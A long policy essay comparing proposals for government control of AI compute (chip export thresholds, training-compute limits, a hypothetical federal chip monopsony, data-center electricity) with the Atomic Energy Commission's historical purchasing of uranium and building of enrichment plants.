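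The Bureau of Industry and Security added performance density in 2023 to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones. Three chips with a TPP of 1,600 each would match the 4,800 limit, but each would need more than 270 square millimeters of silicon to keep its density below 5.92, and more than 500 to get below 3.2. The extra silicon adds to the cost. There is no density test below a TPP of 1,600, however, so ten chips that each score 1,599 fall outside the definition even though together they have slightly more total processing performance than one H200.

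The obvious remedy is to set a limit for the whole cluster. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI set one for reporting purposes. It covered clusters in a single data center with fast internal links and a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second, equivalent to about 100,000 H200s at 16-bit precision. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Officials used TPP for the same purpose in the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from the last days of the Biden administration. Most countries would have received a quota of 790 million TPP, equal to roughly 50,000 high-end chips, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. A government could have doubled its quota by making certain commitments to the United States. A country would have gained nothing by importing its controlled chips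 in smaller units, but the quota limited national imports, which only loosely indicate how much computing power is in any one cluster. The Trump administration never enforced the scheme.

The newest limit applies to remote access. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, requires an exporter to have a license to supply advanced chips to a data center that it knows will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries. Until then, the Bureau had held that renting out computing power over a network was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley.

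"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, or about 758 H200s. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the Bureau adds up capacity across "linked data centers", sites networked to share work and data as one. An operator therefore can't avoid the threshold by dividing one cluster among several buildings. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what an online shop displays. A regulator applying the rule has to know who the customers are, who owns them and what they are doing, and can't learn any of this by examining a chip.

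This limit is less than a hundredth of the one in Biden's order. It also applies to exports of chips that already meet the 3A090 definition, so a data center built entirely from weaker chips would fall outside it. A law on ownership could close that gap by counting every processor in a cluster, but it would then need a minimum size large enough to leave out ordinary business computing. (Whether such a limit could be a basis for state ownership is a separate question.)

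### Thresholds on training runs

A limit on training operations applies to how a model was trained rather than to any machine. Duties begin when the total number of operations used in training exceeds a threshold, usually 10^26 in American rules. Biden's order required developers to report on models trained with more than that, and set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA.

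California adopted a threshold of 10^26 in its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, which requires developers to publish safety information. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25, above which it presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. The AI Diffusion Rule, published as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), also used 10^26. It would have required a license to export the weights of certain closed models, meaning models whose weights the developer keeps private, but the November 2026 rule deleted that control.

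Training operations are a poor basis for defining property because nobody can own a computation that has already happened. A government could own the resulting weights or the cluster that did the work, but the same cluster might perform 10^26 operations on one model or across a thousand small ones. The count also depends on the developer's records, whereas an inspector can identify fissile material by taking a sample. A government can use a training threshold to decide which developers to watch, but not to identify which chips it owns.

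### Algorithmic progress

As researchers improve algorithms and data, the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.7 × 10^25 next year and 2.8 × 10^24 the year after. If bomb design had improved as quickly, the uranium needed for a first-generation weapon would have fallen from 25 kilograms to about 700 grams in two years, and the AEC would have had to reconsider all the loans it had made.

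The university in the earlier example needed eight years for a frontier training run. After two years of sixfold annual gains, it could train an equally capable model on the same chips in about 80 days. The AEC's test for small plants gave a fairly stable result for each plant, but its result for a cluster would change every year.

This has already affected the 10^26 threshold. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in the company's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. About three years after Biden's order introduced the threshold, a rule that covers only models above it would therefore miss some of the world's most capable models.

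Chips still matter when algorithms improve. Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and developers need chips to run experiments and serve customers as well as for the final training run. Better algorithms also help the owners of the largest clusters, who can use them to train even better models. Algorithmic progress weakens the case for a rule based on a fixed number of operations much more than it weakens the general idea that whoever has the most chips can do the most.

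The severity of the problem depends on what the government fears. If it fears a particular capability, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, it has to keep lowering the threshold, which will eventually cover hardware that thousands of organizations own. If it mainly fears whoever is furthest ahead, it can raise the threshold as the largest clusters grow. Congress did not have to make this choice when it passed the 1946 Act, because the amount of plutonium in a bomb was roughly the same whether a country was the first to build one or the tenth.

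A fixed limit on chip performance gradually takes in consumer goods, the reverse of a fixed training limit, which gradually stops covering frontier models. In 2020, Nvidia's best data-center chip scored just above 4,800. By late 2022 the company was selling a graphics card for gamers, the RTX 4090, that scored about 5,285. Under the 2023 rule, anyone exporting that card to China had to notify the Bureau and wait up to 25 days for an answer.

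### Who would revise the limits, and how fast

Supporters of thresholds can reply that officials can change the numbers, much as the Commission could add new fissile materials. Export officials have long done this. *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) adopted a new way of measuring computer performance. In 2016 the Bureau raised the limit for high-performance computers again, as *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary* explains, after the president had reported the new figure to Congress. But the comparison with the Commission is weaker than it looks, because a compute threshold only works if someone keeps revising it. The Commission's list worked without additions, and the power to make them was there in case physicists discovered something new.

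The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Bureau of Industry and Security issue a final rule without first consulting the public, as it did in January 2026, so export control law is not the main obstacle. The Bureau also dislikes long grace periods. When companies asked for more time to adapt to the 2022 rule, it answered that a six-month delay would have let buyers in China stockpile equipment. In principle the Bureau can act faster than the AEC could after 1954, when the AEC needed the president's assent and had to wait thirty days while the matter was before a committee.

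In practice, the government has moved more slowly than that. The Bureau took about a year to close the gap that Nvidia had used for the A800, and the government took well over a year to restrict the H20. If efficiency improves sixfold each year, a threshold that was correct when set would be about fifteen times too high after eighteen months.

Writing future changes into the rule can save time. The Bureau of Industry and Security did this for chip factories, which may not know how fast a customer's design will run and so can use the number of transistors as a substitute. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the transistor limit is scheduled to rise from 30 billion to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. A schedule suits hardware, which improves fairly steadily. For algorithms it would be a guess, and a wrong guess could leave out dangerous models or include harmless ones. The European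 Commission can amend the AI Act's threshold itself. Under California's law, a state agency recommends changes every year from 2027, but the legislature has to enact them.

Officials also need to know when a limit has become outdated. According to Kaplan, public estimates of the compute that went into Claude models have typically been too high. A regulator that relied on such estimates would overestimate the compute that dangerous capabilities require and set the threshold too high. It would need confidential figures from the developers, and probably its own tests of what the models can do.

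The rules also change with politics. The January 2026 revision loosened policy toward China, and the November 2026 rule tightened it for data centers. The AI Diffusion Rule stayed on the books for a year and a half after the Bureau announced that it would not enforce it, and Morrison Foerster describes continuing uncertainty over which parts were still valid. Exporters can tolerate these changes and the uncertainty, at some cost, because a change mainly affects their next sale.

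Under state ownership, changing the threshold would affect chips that people already have. The 1946 promise to compensate owners of newly listed materials cost the government little because the list hardly changed. But a Commission for compute that kept lowering its threshold might have to pay for more clusters every year. If it raised the threshold, it would have to decide whether to sell clusters back, and to whom.

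## The state as sole buyer of uranium

The government would owe no compensation for chips it bought from willing sellers. The AEC got its American uranium this way. The 1946 Act had left most ore in private hands, so from 1947 to 1970 the Commission promised to buy what private miners and mills produced. It owned one mill and, apart from some land it leased to miners, none of the mines. For most of the period it was also the only customer (a monopsony). A miner who disliked the Commission's price could leave his ore in the ground, but he had no buyer outside the Commission's program.

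### Prices, bonuses and roads

At first there was almost no domestic uranium industry to buy from. *Summary History of Domestic Uranium Procurement Under U.S. Atomic Energy Commission Contracts* (Albrethsen and McGinley, 1982) reports that at the end of 1946, 55 men were working in 15 mines on the Colorado Plateau, the high desert around the point where Colorado, Utah, Arizona and New Mexico meet. They were mining vanadium, a metal used in steel, with uranium as a by-product. The Army had bought about 10,000 tons of uranium oxide for the bomb project, only about 15 percent of it from domestic sources.

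In April 1948 the Commission began publishing circulars that listed the prices it would pay. Circular 1 guaranteed at least $3.50 a pound for ten years for the recoverable uranium oxide in high-grade ore, less the cost of refining. The ore had to contain at least 10 percent uranium oxide, and nobody had found any that rich by early 1958, according to a law review article in *Atomic Energy* (Scott and Heppenstall 1958). For the Colorado Plateau, where geologists already knew of deposits, Circular 3 accepted ore with only 0.1 percent. Scott and Heppenstall suspected that the Commission wanted the ten-year guarantee to draw prospectors into unexplored country, while leaving itself free to negotiate over whatever they found.

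Circular 5 replaced the plateau prices with higher ones in February 1949, and the Commission kept it in force, with revisions, until March 1962. It formally covered only certain ores delivered to Monticello, Utah, but the Commission also used it as a guide at its other buying stations and required private mills to pay miners at least as much.

Circular 2 offered a $10,000 bonus for the first 20 tons of ore from a new location, if the ore contained at least 20 percent uranium oxide. Only one company collected it. On April 9, 1958, two days before the offer expired, Lisbon Uranium delivered a truckload from near Moab, Utah, and received $61,016.72, including the bonus. A later circular offered bonuses on more realistic terms for the first production from new mines, with the amount depending on the grade of the ore.

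Miners also needed somewhere to deliver their ore, so the Commission opened buying stations in districts that seemed likely to support a mill. It stockpiled ore until a private company built one, then closed the station and sold the stockpile to the mill. It bought about 3.4 million tons of ore this way, resold nearly three-quarters, and processed the rest in its own mill at Monticello. With other agencies, it improved more than 1,200 miles of road and sent out several hundred geologists, whose findings it published. Where its own drilling found ore on public land it had set aside, it leased the land to miners. The Department of Energy's *Uranium Leasing Program* puts the royalties from these early leases at $5.9 million.

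The Commission mainly wanted concentrate, the uranium oxide that a mill extracts from crushed ore. A company that proposed to build a mill had to show that it had enough ore, skill and money. It then negotiated a price with the Commission based on the costs of ore and milling, expected losses in processing, and a profit. Contracts usually ran for at least five years so that the company could recover the cost of its plant. In return, until 1958, the mill had to deliver its entire output to the Commission, up to an annual maximum, and most mills had to take some ore from independent miners. The Commission could therefore set the terms between miners and mills without owning the mines or the mills.

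### The boom and its cost

Albrethsen and McGinley list the Commission's purchases from uranium mills for each fiscal year, which then began in July. Grouped by period, they are:

| Fiscal years | Uranium oxide (tons) | Cost ($ million) | Average price per pound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1948–1955 | 6,545 | 152 | $11.63 |
| 1956–1962 | 88,074 | 1,586 | $9.00 |
| 1963–1968 | 66,617 | 1,060 | $7.96 |
| 1969–1971 | 12,429 | 160 | $6.44 |
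| Total | 173,666 | 2,958 | $8.52 |

Small purchases from other sources bring the total to about $2.98 billion. Annual purchases grew roughly 150-fold between fiscal 1948 and the peak in fiscal 1961, when the Commission bought 17,646 tons. About 32 mills were built during the program, and 27 were running in 1961. Known and probable ore reserves were about 2 million tons in 1948, and by 1958 known reserves alone exceeded 78 million tons.

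The average price peaked at $12.35 a pound in fiscal 1953, when the Commission was still short of uranium. Scott and Heppenstall credit more efficient milling for the later decline, though a sole buyer that already had plenty of ore could probably also negotiate lower prices. James K. Groves, a Colorado lawyer quoted in *Legal Aspects of Mineral Resources Exploitation*, calculated that uranium oxide from domestic mines accounted for only 6¼ percent of the money Congress appropriated for the Commission up to mid-1966. Private claims supplied more than 97 percent of that uranium. By these measures the program succeeded, and it cost little compared with the weapons program it served.

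The prices the government paid for uranium did not account for the serious harm to miners' health. Several thousand people, many of them Navajo, worked in the new mines, where they breathed radon, a radioactive gas from the ore whose decay products lodge in the lungs. Researchers had reported lung cancer among miners in central Europe as early as 1879, and by 1951 US health officials knew that radon levels in American mines were dangerous and that ventilation would lower them. *The Uranium Miners*, a chapter by the federal Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, describes how little the government did in response. Public Health Service researchers even agreed not to alarm the miners, because mine owners would otherwise have kept the researchers out.

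The Commission could have used its purchase contracts to require safer uranium mines. It was the sole or main buyer of beryllium, a toxic metal used in bombs, and from 1948 its New York office made beryllium plants meet exposure limits. The same office wanted to put health requirements into uranium contracts. Headquarters refused, saying the Atomic Energy Act gave it no authority over mine safety, and moved uranium purchasing to Washington. Merril Eisenbud, the industrial hygienist who had pressed for the requirements, told a Commission advisory committee in 1956 that if the price of ore did not cover the cost of ventilation, "we will have to change the price".

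From 1959 the Commission enforced safety rules in the mines it leased out, and radon levels there fell sharply within ten months. Private mines had no enforceable federal radon standard until 1967. The Commission felt surer of its powers as a landlord than as a customer, which could be an argument for ownership, but the beryllium contracts suggest that it already had enough power as a customer and chose not to use it.

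By 1990, 410 of the 4,100 miners in one study group had died of lung cancer, when about 75 deaths would have been normal. A federal court ruled in 1984 that the miners could not sue the government, and in 1990 Congress offered $100,000 each to miners with certain lung diseases. Under the rules that applied until July 2025, the government has approved 7,098 miners' claims for $709 million and denied 4,286, according to the Department of Justice's *Awards to Date as of 07/27/2026* (2026). Congress then extended the program to people who worked in the industry as late as 1990, and it now runs until the end of 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Radiation Exposure Compensation Act (RECA)* (2026).

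The mills also left tailings, the sandy waste from processing ore. Builders in Grand Junction, Colorado, used some of it in construction, and Congress had to pay for a cleanup. At Green River, Utah, a flash flood carried away about 14,000 tons of tailings.

### What a seller could claim

People who invested in uranium relied on the Commission's promise to buy it, and in 1957 a court had to decide what the promise meant. Radium Mines, Inc. had agreed to buy mining claims, expecting to sell the ore to the government. The Commission refused the ore because it contained so much lime that no mill in the area could recover the uranium. The company could not keep up its payments, lost the claims, and sued.

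The government's lawyers argued that Circular 1 only invited sellers to make offers, which the Commission could turn down. Judge Madden of the Court of Claims disagreed. He wrote that the government had restricted private dealing so heavily that nobody could prudently produce uranium without an assured government market. In his view, if a seller met all the terms, the Commission could neither refuse to buy nor pay only half the guaranteed price.

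The company still lost, because the circular covered only uranium "determined by the Commission to be recoverable", and the Commission had apparently judged this ore correctly. Madden also rejected the argument that the refusal had taken the company's property. A seller could therefore hold the Commission to its price, but the Commission decided which ore qualified, as long as it did not do so arbitrarily. In an ordinary market, the company could have offered its ore to another buyer, perhaps at a discount.

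A harsher term in Circular 3 let the Commission keep ore below the minimum grade without paying the miner, supposedly to cover the cost of weighing and testing. Scott and Heppenstall thought a court would almost certainly strike this clause down. They were less sure whether the Commission could withdraw a guarantee before a miner had delivered anything. By 1958 this was a practical question, because the Commission had begun to cut back.

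### Thirteen years to stop buying

In May 1956 the Commission promised to keep buying uranium concentrate until the end of 1966. From April 1962 it would pay a flat $8 a pound, for up to 500 tons a year from any one mine. Prospectors soon found large deposits in Wyoming and New Mexico, and in October 1957 the Commission announced that it no longer wanted production to grow. In May 1958 it allowed private sales for peaceful purposes, under license. But nuclear power was developing slowly, and no producer made such a sale until 1966.

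In November 1958 the Commission withdrew part of its promise. After March 1962, it would buy uranium only from ore reserves that miners had developed before the announcement. It gave each eligible mine a quota, issuing 800 after receiving requests for more than 2,500 properties. Two years earlier it had rejected a proposal to guarantee tonnages instead of prices, pointing out that this would require quotas, but its open-ended price guarantee led to quotas as well.

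Even the reduced purchases were more than the Commission needed, but stopping in 1966 would probably have ruined the industry. In 1962 it offered to let mills postpone some deliveries until 1967 and 1968, and to buy an additional amount, equal to what they postponed, in 1969 and 1970. Eleven companies accepted. For uranium from a company's own mines, the price in the last two years was 85 percent of its allowable cost plus $1.60, up to a maximum of $6.70 a pound. A company with costs of $4 a pound received $5, a profit of $1. With costs of $6 it received $6.70, a profit of 70 cents, and with costs above $6.70 it lost money. The last contracts expired on December 31, 1970, thirteen years after the Commission had said it had enough uranium.

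Indall (2006), a lawyer for uranium producers, remarks in *A Historical Review* that the industry might have paid more attention to how often its only customer revised the program.

### A federal buyer for AI chips

Suppose the US government, under the Defense Production Act or a new law, became the only customer for AI chips from American designers. It would buy each new chip and then use, lend or resell it. Chips already in use would stay with their owners, but if Nvidia's recent growth continued, the government would hold about half of all the Nvidia chips ever sold, by value, after one year. Nvidia reported data-center revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, up 110 percent from a year earlier. When sales double every year, one year's sales are worth about as much as all earlier sales combined.

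If the government were the sole buyer of AI chips, a year of Nvidia's data-center output, including networking equipment, would cost it about $430 billion at the October rate. That is about half of the roughly $850 billion Congress provided for the entire Defense Department in fiscal 2025. It would take about 6 percent of federal spending, compared with about 0.3 percent for the uranium program in its most expensive year. The government would also have to buy the chips that Google, Amazon and others design.

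The net cost could be much lower, because the government wouldn't have to keep the chips. The AEC resold most of the ore from its buying stations. It also bought 28.6 million pounds of vanadium oxide, mainly so that mills could keep producing uranium, and eventually sold it all for slightly more than it had paid. If a federal chip agency resold each chip at cost after a month, it would have about $36 billion tied up at any time. At 4 percent interest, that would cost about $1.4 billion a year, plus the cost of running the agency. Leasing would be a bigger commitment, because the government would pay the full $430 billion up front and collect rent while the chips lost value.

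A sole buyer might also pay less than $430 billion. Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of its products, was 74.8 percent. If the margin on data-center products is similar, a year's output costs about $108 billion to supply. Nvidia's operating expenses, including research, add about $37 billion a year. The AEC priced concentrate at cost plus a profit, and the same method would set a price for chips far below what customers pay now. The lower price is probably the best financial argument for a federal monopsony, and it is also why Nvidia would fight one.

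The AEC had this bargaining power because almost nobody else wanted uranium, whereas Nvidia has many other customers. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing, divides the quarter's data-center revenue into $60.1 billion from the largest cloud companies and $47.5 billion from smaller clouds, industry and other businesses. To become the sole buyer, the government would have to ban all of these customers from buying the main equipment their businesses run on. Without a ban, it would have to compete with them, and its orders would tend to push prices up.

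A ban would also reach only part of the market. Congress can tell Nvidia whom to sell to, but it can't make foreign companies buy their chips from the U.S. government or stop them from designing their own. If a federal buyer forced down the price of American chips, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC would have good reason to give its factory capacity to foreign designers instead. The AEC also had foreign suppliers, mainly in the Belgian Congo and Canada, but it didn't face thousands of other customers who could outbid it for their ore.

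A purchase guarantee makes more sense for a narrower aim, such as getting more chips made in the United States. Domestic chipmaking capacity, like domestic uranium capacity in 1947, falls well short of what the government might want. A mill contract is a reasonable model, with a cost-based price and a fixed term long enough to pay off the plant. A federal guarantee might change where chips are made, but it would do less for total supply, because there is little sign that chipmakers lack customers and private buyers already make such promises. Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers have risen from $279 billion to $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer.

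The government could also use purchases to set terms without being the only buyer. A large federal order could require chips that report their location, or oblige a cloud company to reserve capacity for universities, much as the AEC made mills take ore from independent miners. Unlike a sole buyer, though, the government could bind only the companies that wanted federal business. Relying on this power is also risky, since the AEC had it for two decades and did not use it to get the uranium mines ventilated.

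Overbuying would be a more expensive mistake with chips than it was with uranium. Uranium oxide keeps indefinitely, so the AEC's surplus was still useful years later. AI chips go out of date quickly. By the export rules' measure, Nvidia's B200 is about seven times as powerful as the company's best data-center chip from four years earlier. A government that took thirteen years to wind down its chip purchases, as the AEC did with uranium, would spend much of that time paying for hardware that few people wanted. To avoid this, the government's contracts would need to fix quantities and an end date from the start, even though chipmakers would then ask for a higher price.

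## State enrichment plants and private data centers: capital and electricity

The AEC left mining to private companies, but it built and owned the plants that enriched the uranium they sold. These plants needed so much equipment and electricity that in the 1950s the AEC became one of the country's largest industrial investors and probably its largest consumer of power. Companies building AI data centers now place similar demands on the grid and are spending far more money.

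### Why gaseous diffusion needed so much power

Gaseous diffusion works because lighter molecules move slightly faster than heavier ones and so get through a porous barrier more often. The plants used uranium hexafluoride, whose molecules weigh 349 atomic mass units with uranium-235 and 352 with uranium-238. One pass can raise the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by a factor of at most 1.00429, the square root of 352/349. Getting from natural uranium to 90 percent uranium-235 requires raising that ratio about 1,250-fold, which would take nearly 1,700 perfect passes. Real stages achieve less, so the actual number was about 3,000, according to *The Oak Ridge Gaseous Diffusion Plant* by Jordan (1967), the plant's superintendent.

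At each stage a compressor forces the gas along the barrier. Half passes through to the next stage, and the rest returns to the stage below. The pores are less than a millionth of an inch wide, so a plant needs acres of barrier to produce a useful amount, and thousands of large motors to drive the compressors. The gas corrodes most metals, so engineers built with nickel and aluminum. Because it is solid at room temperature, operators had to keep the whole plant hot, and a long power failure could have left uranium solidified in the pipes.

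Electricity made up 85 to 90 percent of a diffusion plant's operating costs, according to History Associates' *History of the Production Complex* (1987), a study for the Department of Energy. Few people worked there. Y-12's *A look back at Union Carbide’s [first] 20 Years in Nuclear Energy*, which reprints a company publication from the early 1960s, gives the investment at Oak Ridge and Paducah as more than $300,000 per employee, about ten times the average in the chemical industry. A large data center also needs a lot of capital, draws a heavy and fairly constant electrical load, and has a small staff.

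### The expansion at Oak Ridge, Paducah and Portsmouth

Until 1950 all of the AEC's diffusion capacity was at Oak Ridge. The Commission had approved a new building there, K-29, in March 1949, and its contractor was already working on another, K-31, when the Korean War began in June 1950. In August the National Security Council asked the AEC and the Defense Department how much further they could expand. A joint group started from a doubling of capacity and proposed 1,000 new stages, mostly at a second site so that a single attack would be less likely to destroy both. President Truman approved the plan on October 9, 1950, and a further expansion on January 16, 1952.

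Nine days after the first approval, the AEC chose the Kentucky Ordnance Works, a surplus Army site at Paducah. It had considered only land the government already owned, because this could save six months. The quick choice caused problems later. The AEC expected to need 12,000 construction workers at the peak, but a survey found 600 available rooms in the area. Strikes became so frequent that AEC chairman Gordon Dean personally appealed to the unions.

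The AEC took longer to choose the third site, and local politics largely decided the outcome. Business and civic groups in Louisville objected to having an "atomic plant" nearby. Craft unions in Cincinnati wanted double pay for second-shift work, which would have added about $64 million to the cost. In August 1952 the AEC settled on its third choice, a site near Portsmouth, Ohio, where unemployment was high and the unions agreed to resolve most disputes without striking.

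Even with these troubles, construction was fast. The main buildings at Oak Ridge and Paducah each took 17 to 27 months, according to dates listed by Y-12. One of them, K-33, covered 32 acres. Jordan put the cost of all the new diffusion plants at $1.9 billion. He estimated that plants of the wartime design with the same capacity would have cost nearly $6 billion to build and about $400 million a year more to run. Union Carbide, the operating contractor, had spent the late 1940s improving the barriers and compressors with government money, so the AEC had a much better design ready when it decided to expand.

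### Who built the power stations

The AEC owned the enrichment plants but bought most of their electricity. For Paducah it asked for bids from the private company American Gas & Electric and the federal Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA). It rejected the private bid because the power would have had to travel too far. It accepted TVA's bid over the objection of Commissioner Thomas Murray, who thought that a plant meant to be independent of Oak Ridge should not rely on the same power system. In May 1951 the AEC also signed a contract with Electric Energy, Inc., a group of utilities that built a private power station seven miles from the site, while TVA built another station with its own funds.

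The AEC began talking to power companies before it had chosen the Portsmouth site. Utilities in the region formed the Ohio Valley Electric Corporation (OVEC) on October 1, 1952, and two weeks later OVEC signed a 25-year agreement with the AEC. According to OVEC, it built two coal-fired stations with a combined capacity of about 2,390 megawatts. They were the largest power plants that private industry had built up to that time. Both started up in 1955, less than three years after the contract, and the last unit began running in 1956.

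The AEC also planned for the possibility that it might stop needing the power. History Associates report that the Ohio Valley was attractive partly because cancellation costs would be low there, since local industry could easily absorb the electricity if the plant closed. The AEC told a North Dakota senator who wanted the plant in his state that there would be no such market there. In 1953 OVEC and its sponsoring utilities signed a second agreement that let the utilities buy any power the AEC did not use. The federal contract continued after the AEC was abolished and ended in 2003.

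### The AEC's share of the national economy

Published figures for the AEC's share of US electricity vary widely, partly because they refer to different years. The wartime Army officer Kenneth Nichols claimed that Oak Ridge had used one-seventh of the country's electricity. The American Physical Society's *Kilowatts to Kilotons* calculates that the share in August 1945 was about 0.9 percent, and suggests that Nichols was thinking of a share of TVA's capacity. American Heritage gives 2.5 percent for atomic energy facilities in 1953, when much of the new capacity was still under construction. The highest of the later figures, 6.7 percent for the whole AEC in 1957, comes from Richard Rhodes's history *Dark Sun*, as quoted in *Making of the Atomic Bomb; Dark Sun*, a reader's notes on his books.

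Official data make the 1957 figure plausible. The diffusion plants used an average of 5,250 megawatts in fiscal 1964, before the government cut production, according to *The Atomic Energy Program*, the Atomic Energy Commission's annual report for 1964. National output averaged about 70,500 megawatts from September 1956 to January 1957, according to monthly figures in FRED's *Electric Power Production for United States*, which omits some factories that generated their own power. If the plants already drew 5,250 megawatts then, their share was about 7.4 percent, or somewhat less with those factories included. About 7 percent is a reasonable estimate of the peak. The share later fell because national output kept growing.

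The figures for the AEC's capital investment also differ. In a report on the commission's tenth anniversary, TIME said its investment in nuclear sites and equipment had grown from $1.2 billion in 1947 to almost $7 billion. Rhodes says it grew from $1.4 billion to almost $9 billion by 1955. His starting figure is also higher, so he may be using a broader definition, perhaps one that includes unfinished construction. Both totals cover reactors, laboratories and weapons factories as well as enrichment.

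Rhodes also writes that the new production complexes took more than 11 percent of annual US nickel production, 34 percent of stainless steel and 33 percent of hydrofluoric acid, which is used to make the uranium gas. These numbers should be treated with some caution. It is unclear whether they describe the busiest year or compare several years of purchases with one year of output. For nickel, the country imported most of its supply, so a share of domestic production makes the AEC's demand look larger than it was. The steel figure is striking on any reading, and it helps explain why a program like this could not simply compete for materials in wartime. (The government was rationing several metals during the Korean War.)

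### The AI buildout in 2026

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to make capital investments of $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald 2026), an investor's tally of company reports. Amazon plans to spend $220 billion of that. The four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84 percent more than a year earlier. *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang 2026) gives a similar annual total, nearly three times the level of two years ago. Most of this money is for AI infrastructure, but the totals also include other investments, such as Amazon's warehouses, and some of the spending is abroad. The totals leave out Oracle, xAI and many smaller builders.

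AI's electricity use is harder to measure, because utilities do not meter AI separately from other computing. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a federal research center, estimated in 2024 that all US data centers used 4.4 percent of the country's electricity in 2023 and would use 6.7 to 12 percent by 2028. The low end of that forecast matches Rhodes's figure for the AEC.

AI alone would use roughly 3 to 4.5 percent of average US electricity demand, which is about 500 gigawatts. This estimate uses Epoch AI's count of about 20 million AI chips at the end of 2025. It assumes that each chip needs 1 to 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, that three-quarters of the chips are in the United States, and that they run all the time. The American chips would then need 15 to 22.5 gigawatts.

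Companies have added a good deal of capacity since then. OpenAI and its partners have described their Stargate project as 10 gigawatts for $500 billion, or $50 billion per gigawatt. At that price, the four companies' 2026 spending would pay for about 15 gigawatts if it all went to AI data centers, nearly three times the power all the AEC's diffusion plants used. If three-quarters of this new capacity is also in the United States, AI would use around 5 to 7 percent of US electricity at the end of 2026. This estimate could easily be off by a couple of percentage points.

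Data centers can be built faster than diffusion plants were. xAI says it built its first large cluster in Memphis in 122 days, though it used an existing factory building. Stargate's first campus, in Abilene, Texas, has a planned capacity of about 1.2 gigawatts. Construction started there in June 2024, and the first part was running by September 2025. But schedules slip, and Microsoft recently lowered its spending forecast by $5 billion because, Fitzgerald reports, outside suppliers delivered capacity late.

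The table compares the two programs. The AEC's annual spending is calculated as if all the growth in investment after 1947 came in the six busiest years, which makes the program look slightly larger than it was. The AEC's shares of output are based on the U.S. Department of Commerce's figure of $412 billion for 1956 gross national product, and the AI shares are based on an assumed US economy of about $32 trillion.

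| | AEC in the 1950s | AI data centers in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending per year | $1.0–1.3 billion | $720–740 billion (four companies) |
| As a share of national output | 0.2–0.3% | about 2.3% |
| Total investment to date, as a share of one year's output | about 2% | more than 6% (four companies, all purposes) |
| Share of national electricity | about 7% in 1957 | 5–7%, a rough estimate for AI alone |
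| Time to build | 17–27 months per building | 4–15 months to first operation in the two examples |

### What the comparison supports

The 1950s program is a precedent for a government building an industry that uses several percent of the nation's electricity, but a much weaker one for the capital required. Relative to the economy, the four companies spend seven to ten times as much each year as the AEC invested in all its facilities. Even the AEC's full running costs, which TIME put at $2 billion a year, were only about half a percent of national output. To replace the companies' investment, a government would need a new program with a budget nearly as large as the Defense Department's.

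Each dollar of capital also created far more electricity demand in enrichment than it does in AI. Enrichment equipment was cheap compared with the power it used, so the AEC reached 7 percent of the grid's demand by adding $1.9 billion of diffusion plants. In AI, most of the cost is in the chips, so a federal power program for data centers would be far cheaper than a federal chip program. It would also be closer to what the government has done before.

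The AEC's planning was also simpler, because the diffusion plants made one product, almost all of it for the US military. A public owner of data centers would have many kinds of customers and would have to decide how much capacity to build for training and how much for running finished models.

Enrichment technology improved a great deal, but the AEC could install the improvements in its existing plants. It began adding better barriers and compressors in 1955, and in 1967 the wartime building at Oak Ridge was still part of the same cascade as the buildings from the 1950s. Data-center owners can keep the building, the cooling and the power connection for decades, but they have to replace the chips, which are the most expensive part, every few years.

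### The 1964 cutback and the risk of overbuilding

According to History Associates, the AEC had realized by 1953 that it had built too much. President Eisenhower wanted savings, so the AEC put one new plutonium fabrication plant on standby, which saved about $1 million a year. The large cuts came only a decade later. Jordan, however, recalled that military requirements exceeded the diffusion plants' capacity for many of the years after 1946. The two accounts may be compatible, since the first covers the whole production system and the second only enrichment. They also show how hard it was to tell whether there was a surplus. The plants sold very little on an open market, so the AEC could not detect a surplus from falling prices and depended on the military's own statement of how much it needed.

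President Johnson announced the first cut in his State of the Union message on January 8, 1964. He ordered a 25 percent reduction in enriched uranium output and the closure of four plutonium reactors, and called on the Soviet Union to do the same (Smith 1964, *LBJ will cut budget, nuclear output*, UPI). He announced further cuts in April. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, the two steps together would lower enriched uranium production by 40 percent and plutonium production by 20 percent, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced Soviet reductions the same day.

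The AEC planned to cut power use at the diffusion plants by 2,280 megawatts, about 43 percent. Portsmouth accounted for 1,100 megawatts of the cut, nearly half the capacity of OVEC's two stations. Most of the saving was in electricity, since the AEC expected to eliminate only about 500 of the plants' 5,100 jobs. The agreement with the sponsoring utilities gave OVEC a way to sell the power the AEC no longer wanted. The AEC's early attention to cancellation costs looks wise in hindsight.

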